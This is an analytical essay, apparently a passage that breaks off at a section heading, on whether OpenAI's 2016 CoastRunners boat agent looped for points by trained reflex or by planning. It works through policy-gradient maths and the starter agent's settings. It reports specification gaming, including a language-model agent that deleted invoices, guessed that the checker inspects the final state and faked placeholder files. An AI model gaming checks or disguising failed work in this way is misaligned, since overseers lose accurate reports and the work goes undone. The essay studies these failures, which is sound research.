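# The CoastRunners looping boat: trained reflex or plan?

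## The boat, the score and the question of planning

CoastRunners is a web game in which the player races a boat round a course against other boats. AI researchers know it mainly for an experiment that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI blog post published on 21 December 2016. OpenAI had trained a program to play the game by trial and error, with the score as the measure of success, and the program ended up driving in circles instead of finishing the race.

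Most people who play CoastRunners think the aim is to finish the race quickly and, if possible, first. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress along the course. The OpenAI team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained boat circled widely in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It often caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. OpenAI reported that it still scored more than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

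Clark and Amodei write that the agent "finds" the lagoon, which could mean two things. Trial and error during training may have led to the loop and produced a boat that simply reacts to what is on the screen. Or the trained boat may have worked out, while playing, that circling in the lagoon scores more points than following the course. Distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning used in the experiment.

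### How a score shapes a player

The policy is the part of the program that plays the game. It is a neural network that turns what is on the screen, and any memory it keeps, into the next key press. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step, the training algorithm receives a number called the reward, which here is the gain in the game's score. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights based on these rewards.

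In rough outline, the network receives a picture of the game as a grid of pixel values and gives each available key a probability. The program picks a key at random according to those probabilities and presses it, and the game advances by a fraction of a second. If the boat has hit a target in that time, the score rises, and the increase is the reward for the step; otherwise the reward is zero. The network then receives the next picture. After a number of these steps, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that key presses followed by more reward than expected become more likely in response to similar pictures.

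OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), published on 5 December, announced the software platform on which Clark and Amodei's team had begun running experiments. Agents on the platform took in screen pixels and put out key presses. For many games, a separate network read the score off the screen and passed it on as the reward. According to the announcement, agents at the time usually started from scratch and would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" while they learned to repeat whatever earned a reward. The exact algorithm used to train the boat is not on record.

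A single step's reward is a poor guide to good play, because the key press that points the boat at a target earns nothing until the boat gets there. Training algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the key press at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned immediately. The formula has no term for the race, so the finish line can influence the weights only through its effect on the score.

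### Searching in training, searching in play

This kind of training is a search in which the algorithm tries many ways of behaving, most of them useless, and strengthens those that earn points. On the simplest account of the boat, an early version of the policy steered into the lagoon by accident and hit a target. The weights shifted slightly towards whatever it had been doing, and over many repetitions the boat came to circle steadily. If the engineers then stop training, the search ends and the weights stay fixed, though the policy still turns pictures into key presses.

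The other kind of search would take place inside the policy while it plays. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights, but the network it produces may or may not be one. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably, though the person who designed it did all the searching. They also give the example of evolution, which selected both plants and people. Most plants carry out responses that selection has already fixed, while people also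 work things out as they go.

A recent toy version of the boat race shows that a very simple policy can produce this sort of exploit. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a five-by-five board on which a track with four arrow tiles surrounds a wall. Every move costs one point, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow earns three. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can also net one point every two moves by stepping on and off a single arrow tile from the correct side, which makes no progress around the track. The networks in this experiment see the whole board at each move and have no memory of earlier moves, and a network trained only on those points learns the on-and-off trick. On a board this small, the trick requires only a preferred move for each square, which training can install directly.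 The toy case therefore shows that training alone can produce such an exploit, but CoastRunners is a far richer game, so it remains open whether the boat's looping involved anything more.

### Three boats that make the same turn

Suppose the boat has just knocked over the third target and is pointing towards the lagoon's exit and the rest of the course. The program then presses the key that turns the boat back into the lagoon. At least three different things could be happening at that moment.

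The boat could be playing back a memorised sequence of key presses. It would then turn left because left comes next in the sequence, whatever the screen shows, even if another racer had just nudged it off line. This method works very well in some games. The Arcade Learning Environment is a standard set of Atari games for testing learning programs, and in its original form a game nearly always started in the same state and responded to the same key presses in the same way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute that takes advantage of this by keeping a tree of everything it has tried and following the best run so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known learning method whose network picks its moves from the screen. The experimenters then added a 25 per cent chance, at every step, that the game would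 repeat the previous key press instead of the new one. The Brute's average dropped to 308, while DQN's dropped only to 3,123.

A memorised list of key presses would have been much less reliable in CoastRunners. OpenAI explained that agents on Universe played in real time, with fluctuating delays in both what they saw and when their key presses took effect. The boat also kept colliding with others, so a fixed list would soon have fallen out of step with the targets. A boat with its steering key held down would also go round in circles, but it would need a good deal of luck to keep meeting the targets just as they came back. A pure recording therefore seems unlikely, although this is an inference from the set-up, not the result of a test on the boat.

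A trained reflex is a better candidate. Here the term means a response to the current situation that the network learned in training and carries out without comparing possible futures. At the turn, the network receives a picture with the shoreline at a certain angle and open water ahead. Its weights convert that picture into a high probability for the left key, because left turns in similar pictures tended to come before points during training. The computation doesn't include a second route. If something bumps the boat, the picture changes and the key press changes with it, so a boat of this kind can recover from a crash and keep circling. The boat can also reach targets just as they return without the network forecasting this, as long as something on the screen or in the network's memory reliably signals that a target is about to return.

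The third possibility is planning, in which the network predicts the results of several courses of action as it acts and uses those predictions to choose one. Some of the network's activity at the turn would represent what follows if the boat goes left, perhaps three targets within a few seconds, and some would represent what follows if it carries on, perhaps a few scattered targets and then the end of the race. The key press would depend on which predicted outcome had the higher value. The network could have learned to do this without OpenAI designing it to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence of planning inside game-playing agents whose training was model-free, meaning that it gave them no explicit model of how their world responds to actions. Knowing how OpenAI trained the boat would therefore not be enough to rule out planning.

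Mixtures are possible as well. A boat could settle on the lagoon by planning and then steer round it by reflex.

### Why the film does not settle it

Film of the loop is evidence against the memorised list, because a boat that gets knocked about and still returns to the targets on time is probably responding to the screen. The film barely helps distinguish the reflex from the planner, because both would press the same keys in the same places. The planner would run its comparison afresh on every lap but reach the same answer, since nothing about the lagoon has changed, and the film would show only the resulting turn. Hubinger and colleagues state the general principle that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, and its input-output behaviour does not settle the question.

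Chess gives a reason to doubt that the skill of the loop, with its timing and surprising choice of place, is evidence of planning. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on positions from ten million games, with possible moves rated by Stockfish, a strong chess engine that searches ahead. The network gives each legal move a learned score and plays the highest, without explicitly exploring any line of play. It found the complete correct solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, while AlphaZero, a program that ran 400 simulations of how the game might continue, managed 95.6 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network was not just recalling them. AlphaZero with its search still came out ahead when the programs played each other. The network is also a slightly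 awkward example of a reflex, because it compares moves and may do some look-ahead within its layers. Still, it would be hard to tell from the puzzle results alone which program had searched.

A system can also plan without its behaviour showing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, in which earlier work had identified learned look-ahead. They found puzzles where the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, appeared in the network's middle layers but a different move replaced it in the final output. The look-ahead was running normally in those cases. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against the preferences that had overridden it, they recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. Judged by the moves alone, the failures would have looked like a lack of foresight.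 The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports something similar in agents trained without any explicit model, whose implicit planning was detected only with analysis tools borrowed from neuroscience.

### What hangs on the answer

OpenAI's choice of reward was flawed under all three descriptions of the boat. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained that a reward for hitting targets along the way changed the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, from racing to circling. This explanation concerns the reward and the game, so it would hold even if the boat were only replaying a fixed sequence of moves. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way* that the reward cannot be judged apart from the surroundings. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if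 there had been no lagoon. Whether the experiment also produced a system that looks for loopholes by itself remains open.

Some present-day systems come much closer to that description. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training language models to carry out tasks by typing commands at a computer, describes an agent that was supposed to extract figures from a set of invoices but accidentally deleted the documents. The agent wrote in its reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state", then created placeholder files under the old names and filled in the results by hand. The attempt scored zero. Written reasoning is not always a faithful record of what produced an action, but in the agent's text a guess about the checker comes before the choice of what to do, whereas the boat left no such record. The invoice agent is not an isolated case. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner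 (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that every model they tested exploited flaws in its instructions at non-negligible rates in most of their eight settings. Behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while missing what the designer wanted is usually called specification gaming.

Whether the boat reacted or planned matters most for how to fix it. If it ran on reflexes, only training searched for loopholes. Engineers could change the targets, retrain and check the result, and the finished boat would not look for new exploits on its own. A planner that aimed at points could exploit a weakness in an unfamiliar course on its first visit, without further training. Clark and Amodei's proposed remedies all change the training signal: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar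 games. Demonstrations of people finishing the race would give a reflex boat different reflexes, but they would help with a planner only to the extent that they also changed its goal.

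## What the 2016 records show about the agent

Whether the boat reacted or planned depends on the network that steered it, and very little about that network is public. In OpenAI's post of 21 December 2016, Clark and Amodei refer only to an "RL agent", short for reinforcement-learning agent, without naming the algorithm or describing the network. They also don't say how long the training took, how many times they ran it or how many of those runs ended in the lagoon.

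Anything more specific about how the boat worked has to come from later recollections or from other software and articles OpenAI produced around the same time.

### What Amodei and Clark said later

Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for a podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, seven months after the post. Amodei said that the targets in the lagoon also gave the boat turbo, which made it go faster and faster, and that he could not change the points rule because it was part of the game. The turbo helps explain why such a small circle scored so many points, although extra speed would have helped only until the boat reached the targets as fast as they reappeared. Amodei also called the looping "the correct solution", meaning that it gets the most points. Neither he nor Clark has published a calculation showing that no other route scores higher.

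In the same interview, Amodei said he had hoped to train agents on one Flash racing game and watch how they misbehaved on another. A test like that on the boat would help show how it chose its moves, but neither man reports one.

Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, credits Amodei with finding the behaviour. He also recalls that the team had been training "agents" on the game, so there was probably more than one run. He remembers the boat repeatedly driving through a single high-score barrel, but the 2016 post describes three targets. The post is better evidence on such details because it accompanied the recording, while Clark was speaking almost nine years later.

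Neither man names the algorithm in these accounts. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* also tells the story. According to Readsome's summary of the book, Amodei was training the boat himself and realised that it was doing exactly what he had instructed. The summary's passage on the boat doesn't mention the training method, but the summary is short, and the book may still describe it.

### Two claims about the score

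OpenAI claims that looping earned more than is possible by completing the course normally. It also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The claim about normal racing compares the boat's score with the most points any boat could collect on the way to the finish. The team could have worked out that maximum by adding up the points for the targets along the route, or they could have used the best score anyone had reached while finishing. The second method would be weaker evidence, since a better racer might come along. Clark and Amodei do not state the maximum or explain how they arrived at it.

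The looping boat's score also depended on when the game stopped. A boat stops earning points when it finishes the race, so without a cut-off, any loop that earned points would eventually outscore any race. The training code that OpenAI published that month ends an episode when the game ends or after a preset number of steps, but the limit for CoastRunners, if there was one, is unknown. The looping boat may therefore have earned points faster than a racing boat could, or more slowly for longer.

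The human comparison has other gaps. Clark and Amodei do not report the raw scores, how much they varied, how many people played, how much practice the players had or whether anyone told them to aim for points. The missing instructions matter because most people play to finish the race. If the players were racing while the agent was collecting points, the 20 per cent figure compares two different activities, and a person who knew about the lagoon might have matched the agent's score.

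OpenAI disclosed more about the game Pong when it launched Universe. On a scale from −21 to 21, its agent scored +17, while people playing the same version scored only −11. OpenAI explained that the people did badly because the game ran so fast. Readers can therefore see how much the conditions contributed to the agent's lead in Pong, but they can't for CoastRunners.

Together, the two claims imply that human players averaged more than five-sixths of the maximum score from a normal race. If they averaged 1,000 points, the boat averaged 1,200, and the maximum must be below that. Such a high average is possible if the targets are easy to hit, but it seems high for ordinary players. Perhaps "possible" was used loosely to mean "achieved so far", or perhaps the two claims refer to different runs.

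### What Universe gave the agent

A Flash game on Universe ran in a Chrome browser inside a container, a sealed package of software that can run on many different machines. The agent connected to it through VNC, a remote-desktop system that carried the pictures and key presses. The score was harder to obtain. With Atari games, researchers could read it from the game's memory, but Flash games stored it in too many different ways. OpenAI found that off-the-shelf text recognition worked poorly with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and objects that covered the digits, so the team built a convolutional network, a type suited to images, to read the score. The container sent the network's readings to the agent's side over a separate connection.

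The boat's reward was a reading of the score, so a misread digit would have counted as points won or lost. Clark and Amodei attribute the loop to the placement of the targets, and nothing in their account suggests reading errors. The team may also have rescaled the rewards. OpenAI reported at the launch that reinforcement learning had worked on "several racing Flash games" after standard tricks such as reward normalization, which adjusts rewards to a convenient range. It did not list the games, so it is unclear whether CoastRunners was one of them.

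OpenAI also measured the delays in Universe's real-time play, using the online game slither.io. The agent's reaction time averaged about 150 milliseconds over the public internet. The picture took 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent took 10 to compute its action, and the action took 30 to have an effect. The total fell to 40 milliseconds when everything ran on one machine. OpenAI put the human average at about 250 milliseconds.

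These conditions make it unlikely that the agent planned the way a chess engine does, by trying a move on an internal board, computing what could follow and taking the move back. A Universe agent received only the live screen, so it would have needed its own working model of CoastRunners to search this way. OpenAI also warned developers that an agent could not take "thinking breaks", because the game carried on whether or not the agent acted. A trained network could still have done some look-ahead in the few milliseconds it took to produce each key press.

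### The published starter agent

The closest thing to a record of how the boat agent was built is universe-starter-agent, a program OpenAI (2016) released with the platform. It learns to play Universe games using asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). This is a policy-gradient method, which means that training makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher return than expected. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second output of the same network that estimates the expected return. "Asynchronous" means that several copies of the agent, called workers, play separate games and send their weight changes to a shared set of weights without waiting for one another.

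For a Flash game, the program shrinks each picture and turns it grey. Four convolutional layers then pick out patterns such as edges and shapes, each halving the width and height of its input. The result passes into a recurrent memory, which combines it with numbers carried over from earlier pictures. The network uses the memory's output to compute the probabilities of the available actions and the critic's estimate.

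| Part of the starter agent | Setting for Flash games |
|---|---|
| Picture | 128 by 200 pixels, grey, 5 a second |
| Image layers | four, with 32 filters each |
| Recurrent memory | 256 units (an LSTM), starting blank in each episode |
| Default actions | no key, left, right, up, down, x |
| Discount | 0.99 |
| Play collected at a time | 20 steps, or four seconds |
| Bonus for keeping key choices varied | entropy with a weight of 0.01 |
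| Learning rate | 0.0001 |

These settings give a network of about 3.7 million weights, nearly all of them in the recurrent memory. The code contains no lookahead routine. It never tries a move on a copy of the game or generates alternative courses of action, and it doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose the key at that step. If an agent of this design plans, the planning must happen inside the network, in the computation that turns a picture and a memory into probabilities.

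The reward is not an input to the network either. Only the training algorithm receives it, so an agent like this could learn from points without any direct signal that it had just earned some. The network might still have been able to see the score, because Universe read it from the same screen and the starter code crops the picture to the game window without covering the digits. But shrinking the picture may have blurred the digits too much to read.

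OpenAI would probably have had to change some of these settings for a boat race. The default list allows only one key at a time, so in a game where the up arrow accelerates, the agent could not accelerate and steer at once. OpenAI gave Neon Race, the Flash racing game it used as an example, a special list with combinations such as "left up". The published code has no such list for CoastRunners. OpenAI kept editing the code after 2016, so small details may date from after the boat agent was trained.

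### How likely it is that the boat worked this way

The evidence that the boat agent was trained with a policy-gradient method is circumstantial but fairly strong. OpenAI released the starter agent in the same month as the boat post, and that agent could learn Flash racing games on the same platform. The launch credits list Amodei and Harri Edwards for "RL baselines", the standard agents that others are compared against. Amodei was one of the two people behind the boat post, so he had worked on agents of this general kind. He also told Wiblin that the workers applying OpenAI's algorithm on Universe had to be asynchronous. That fits A3C well, although other methods can use asynchronous workers.

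These records don't prove that the boat used A3C. OpenAI describes the starter agent as a basic implementation, tuned for Pong and not guaranteed to work on other tasks, so its own researchers may have used something better. Universe users could also choose methods other than policy gradients. *coaster_racer_bot*, an outsider's winning entry in a coding challenge, learned a different Flash racing game, CoasterRacer, by deep Q-learning. This method trains a network to estimate the return for each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

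The exact training method matters less than one might expect in deciding between reflex and plan. A3C and deep Q-learning are both model-free, and neither includes a search routine in its standard form. With either one, evidence of planning would have to come from examining or testing the network. This would be different if OpenAI had given the boat an explicit model of the game and a program to search it, but none of the accounts suggests that it did.

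### A possible head start from human play

The boat may have started by imitating human players, although the usual account is that it started with random key presses. Clark, in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, told game developers that OpenAI seeded its Universe agents with examples of good human play. In this technique, called behavioural cloning, researchers record what people see and which keys they press, and train the network to make the same choices. They then switch to reinforcement learning on the score. Clark explained that this helps when the first reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions, since an agent pressing keys at random will rarely complete it.

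No source found states whether the boat's agent was first trained on human examples. They would have been less necessary in CoastRunners than in many games, because targets lie along the route and even a poorly steered boat should soon hit one. The starter agent shows that a racing agent could learn without them. It begins with random weights, and OpenAI reported that with 16 workers it reached 80 per cent of the maximum score in Neon Race within one to two hours, and the full score in about twelve.

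OpenAI's boat post lists learning from human demonstrations among its remedies, which is a slight further hint that the boat had not begun by imitating people. The hint is only slight because the remedy uses imitation instead of a hand-written reward, whereas Clark's seeding uses it only as a starting point. A boat could have learned to race from human examples and then started looping in the lagoon once it was trained on the score.

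If that is what happened, the boat would have begun as a passable racer, and training on the reward would have taught it to leave the course. That is a stronger effect than keeping a beginner in the first spot where it scored points. It would still not be evidence of planning, because behavioural cloning also trains a network to match key presses to pictures.

### Whether anyone could run the experiment again

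OpenAI soon moved away from Universe. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that the project had been a little ahead of its time and that its asynchronous communication was very hard to combine with machine learning. In April 2018, OpenAI wrote in *Retro Contest*, its announcement of a competition on a replacement platform, that it had not been able to get good results from Universe. The games ran asynchronously and only in real time, and reading a game's state from the screen was often unreliable.

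That verdict covers the platform as a whole, not the boat specifically, but it is still a reason to want the raw scores and the results of repeated runs. The same announcement describes a similar exploit on the newer platform, where an agent slipped through the walls of a game level to get a higher score. OpenAI had trained that agent with PPO, a later policy-gradient method. The example makes it more plausible that policy-gradient training could have produced the boat's loop, but it does not identify the boat's algorithm.

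Anyone repeating the experiment today would have OpenAI's starter agent and the part of Universe that runs on the agent's side, but OpenAI has retired both, and they rely on software from 2016. The game would also need a browser with Flash, which Adobe stopped supporting at the end of 2020. OpenAI distributed the browser, the games and the score reader as a container image, and said only that it would release the source code for that part in the future. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with reward functions. A rerun would require a working copy of the image that includes CoastRunners and a way to read its score. Without these, someone would have to rebuild the set-up around the original game.

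Even a successful rerun of the training would produce a different boat, because the starting weights and the choice of keys involve chance, the delays vary, and nobody outside the original team knows the settings. If the new boat looped, researchers could move its targets and examine its network to learn what this kind of training tends to produce. If it finished the race instead, that might only be because of a different discount or key list, so the result would be weak evidence about the 2016 boat.

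## How policy-gradient training can produce the loop

OpenAI's starter agent learned by a policy-gradient method, and the boat probably did too. Such a method can turn a few lucky hits into steady circling, even if the network never predicts where a route leads. The mathematics mostly concerns how the weights should change after a key press.

### The rule for changing the weights

Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to key press $a$ in situation $s$. The situation covers the picture and whatever the network's memory holds, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the average return after pressing $a$ in that situation. The expected return from a single choice is then

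$$J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. If later behaviour stays as it is, the gradient is $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. That sum requires the outcome of every possible key, but the boat can only press one. Calculus offers a way round this, because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$:

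$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q(s,a)$$

Each term now includes the probability of pressing that key, so the sum is an average over what the policy does. The algorithm can estimate it by letting the policy play and recording what happens. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced A3C, traces this kind of estimate to REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams published in 1992. The logarithm also compensates for rarity by giving a key that the policy seldom presses a larger push each time it is pressed.

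The same trick works for a whole run of the game. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the game's responses, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{run})=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\text{a term for the starting position}$$

The second sum describes how CoastRunners itself behaves, including the boat's momentum, the other racers and the rule that makes targets reappear. None of this depends on the policy's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The algorithm can therefore improve the policy without a model of the game, which is why the method is called model-free.

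In practice, the algorithm subtracts the return it expected from the return it received. The change in the weights after one key press is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\big(G_t-V(s_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from that situation. The difference in the brackets is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the key more likely in that situation and in others that the network represents similarly, and a negative one makes it less likely.

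Subtracting the estimate reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. The average stays the same because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the subtracted part averages to $V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$. In a lagoon full of targets, points follow almost any key press, so without the subtraction, training would raise the probability of nearly every key press, and raise the good ones only slightly more than the rest.

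### The critic, chance and the entropy bonus

The critic learns alongside the policy. After each batch of play, OpenAI's starter code moves the critic's estimates closer to the returns that followed. Each estimate is a single number that predicts the return the present policy will get from the current situation. The critic does not produce separate estimates for staying in the lagoon and for leaving it.

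The critic also estimates the rewards that come after each four-second stretch of play. The starter code adds this estimate to the discounted rewards from that stretch. A target ten seconds away can therefore affect the current key press only through the critic, whose estimates for earlier moments rise gradually over many updates.

The program draws each key at random from the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 70 per cent in some situation, the program will press something else about three times in ten. These departures allow training to test whether another key would have been better.

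A policy that became certain too early would stop producing such departures. The starter code guards against this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

With six possible actions, the entropy ranges from 0, when one action has probability 1, to about 1.79, when all six are equally likely. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the entropy bonus improved exploration by discouraging "premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies".

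At the starter agent's weight of 0.01, the bonus is weak. If the returns from two keys differ by $D$, the reward and the bonus balance when the odds in favour of the better key are $e^{D/0.01}$ to 1. If each target counts as one point and the better key is worth 0.02 points more, the odds are about 7 to 1, so the policy presses the worse key about 12 per cent of the time. If the difference is 0.1 points, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The bonus therefore preserves variety mainly where the choice hardly matters. That may be often, because the agent presses five keys a second and can usually correct a poor press with the next one.

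### From a lucky hit to a closed circle

The following is a reconstruction of how the boat probably learned, assuming it started from scratch with a method like the starter agent's.

The starter code gives the policy's output layer very small initial weights, so all the keys begin with nearly equal probability and the boat wanders. Sometimes it hits a target by chance, either on the course or in the lagoon. The critic had not predicted the points, so the advantage is positive, and the key presses of the previous few seconds all become slightly more likely. Many of those presses had nothing to do with the hit. But useless presses come before misses about as often as before hits, so over many runs the changes to their probabilities tend to cancel out, while the presses that steered the boat toward a target keep becoming more likely.

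Next, after knocking over one target in the lagoon, the boat sometimes happens to turn towards another, and the turn gets credit for the extra points. By now the critic has begun to give higher estimates for pictures of the lagoon, so a turn that keeps the boat among the targets can have a positive advantage even before the next hit, while a turn out into empty water can have a negative one.

In the third stage, the boat's path closes into a circle. Suppose that after hitting the third target, the boat turns back to where the first one stood, and the first target has reappeared. The policy already favours the right keys in this situation because the boat has been in it before, so repeating the circle doesn't require new luck, as hitting two targets in a row did.

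Once the boat starts to circle, it gets more practice at circling. This is because A3C is an on-policy method, which learns from the behaviour of the current policy. As the boat spends more time in the lagoon, more of the training data comes from there and less from the rest of the course. A3C's workers also share their weights, so if one learns to circle, the change soon affects all the others' boats.

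Once the critic's estimates match what the circle earns, an ordinary lap has an advantage near zero and changes the weights very little. Training then refines the loop mainly through departures from the usual lap. The policy shifts towards a slightly tighter line that reaches a target sooner, because it earns more than expected, and away from a wide turn that misses a target, because it earns less.

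The same method can produce ordinary racing if the reward depends on progress. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested A3C on TORCS, a 3D car-racing simulator. The agent's only input was the screen image, and its reward was proportional to its speed along the centre of the track. A car circling on one spot would have received very little reward. After about 12 hours of training, A3C performed best of the methods compared. The two games differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that A3C has no general tendency to go round in circles.

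### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the reward can favour the loop. The discount of 0.99 and the rate of five steps a second come from the starter agent, and the other numbers are invented. Every target is worth one point. A boat hits one every 17 steps (3.4 seconds) in the lagoon and every 25 steps (5 seconds) on the course.

Counting from the moment of a hit, the loop's discounted return is

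$$1+0.99^{17}+0.99^{34}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^{17}}=\frac{1}{1-0.843}\approx 6.4$$

The course gives

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^{25}}=\frac{1}{1-0.778}\approx 4.5$$

This overstates the points available from following the course, because it assumes that the targets never run out. In a real race, the boat can't earn any more points after it crosses the finish line.

A bonus for finishing would make little difference while the boat was far from the finish line. A reward 60 seconds away is 300 steps in the future, so discounting reduces it to about 5 per cent of its value ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). At that distance, a bonus worth ten targets would add only about half a target to the return. The bonus would have more influence as the boat approached the line, but a boat circling in the lagoon never gets there.

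The number of steps per second also matters. At 60 steps a second, a ten-second lap would take 600 steps, and with the same discount a target one lap away would keep only about 0.2 per cent of its value. OpenAI said it ran agents at five frames a second because the algorithms of the time "struggle with dependencies over many timesteps". At a slower rate, a lap takes fewer steps, so targets up to a full lap away keep enough value to affect training.

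Now reduce the policy to a single weight $\theta$ and a single choice between loop and course. The probability of choosing the loop is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

The difference between the two returns is $D=6.37-4.50=1.87$. If the critic is accurate, it expects the average of the two returns, weighted by how often the policy makes each choice. The two possible choices then have these values:

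| Choice | Probability | Gradient of its log-probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | $p$ | $1-p$ | $(1-p)D$ |
| Course | $1-p$ | $-p$ | $-pD$ |

Multiplying across each row, adding the two results and applying a learning rate of 0.1 gives the expected change in $\theta$ per update:

$$0.1\,\big[p(1-p)^2D+(1-p)p^2D\big]=0.1\,D\,p(1-p)$$

In both rows, training pushes the boat towards the loop. Taking the loop does better than expected, so it becomes more likely, while taking the course does worse than expected and becomes less likely.

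To move from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, $\theta$ has to rise from $-2.20$ to $2.20$. If the individual updates are small, the number of them is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{1}{0.1\,D}\int_{-2.20}^{2.20}\frac{d\theta}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{0.187}\int_{-2.20}^{2.20}\left(2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta=\frac{26.6}{0.187}\approx 142$$

So the preference reverses in about 140 updates. Learning is much slower at first if the loop is rare. By the same formula, raising the loop's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 510 updates, because a policy that almost never tries the loop gets little information about it.

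This example can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI's boat took to learn the loop, because a real network has millions of weights, its critic is often wrong, and "take the loop" is a long series of key presses. But it does show that the comparison between loop and course happens during training. The values 6.4 and 4.5 affect the policy through many updates, which leave a weight of about 2.2. The finished policy then chooses the loop nine times out of ten without calculating either value again.

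### How the boat could meet the targets on time

In OpenAI's description, the boat reaches the targets just as they reappear, which is the detail that looks most purposeful. Training could have produced this timing without the boat knowing when the targets were due. The boat would have tried circles of different lengths, and training would have strengthened those that earned more reward.

To continue the invented example, suppose that a target reappears 50 steps after the boat hits it. The lagoon has three targets, spaced evenly around the circle. The number of points per minute then depends on how long the boat takes to go round:

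| Steps per circle | What happens at each target | Targets per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The boat comes 10 steps too early and scores only on every second lap | 11 |
| 45 | The boat comes 5 steps too early and scores only on every second lap | 10 |
| 51 | The boat arrives one step after the target returns | 18 |
| 60 | The boat arrives 10 steps after the target returns | 15 |
| 70 | The boat arrives 20 steps after the target returns | 13 |

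If targets return 50 steps after being hit, a boat that takes 70 steps per lap would gain from any small change that shortened its lap. Below 50 steps the gains stop abruptly, because the boat arrives before the targets return. Training that starts from longer laps therefore pushes the boat towards a 50-step lap, on which it reaches each target just as it returns. The boat would appear to have excellent timing, although the network may contain nothing that represents the 50-step interval.

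Steering by sight could make the timing more reliable. If a target is visible ahead, the policy can steer toward it. If the target's place is still empty, the policy can hold a slightly wider turn, which uses up time until the target appears. Training would strengthen both responses because points tend to follow them. A network with memory could also learn to track roughly how long ago it hit a target. This would be a kind of internal timer, but it still wouldn't require the network to compare routes.

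With the same numbers, a memorised key sequence would soon fail. Suppose delays and bumps randomly make each lap one step longer or shorter. A fixed list of keys cannot correct these errors, so they accumulate, and after 25 laps the list would typically be about five steps, or one second, out of time. In the invented example, arriving even one step early is enough to miss a target. A policy that steers by what is on the screen can correct the error on every lap.

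Rivals cause a similar problem, because steering around a boat on the left requires different keys from steering around one on the right. A policy that responds to the picture will therefore earn more reward than one that presses the same keys regardless, and training will tend to favour it.

Delay still affects an agent that reacts to the screen. According to OpenAI's notes on the starter agent, it solved Pong in under two hours when the agent and the game ran close together on the cloud, but had difficulty when the game was on the cloud and the agent was elsewhere. Delay may matter less in CoastRunners than in Pong, since a boat that turns a little late can often still reach its target.

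### In what sense training searched

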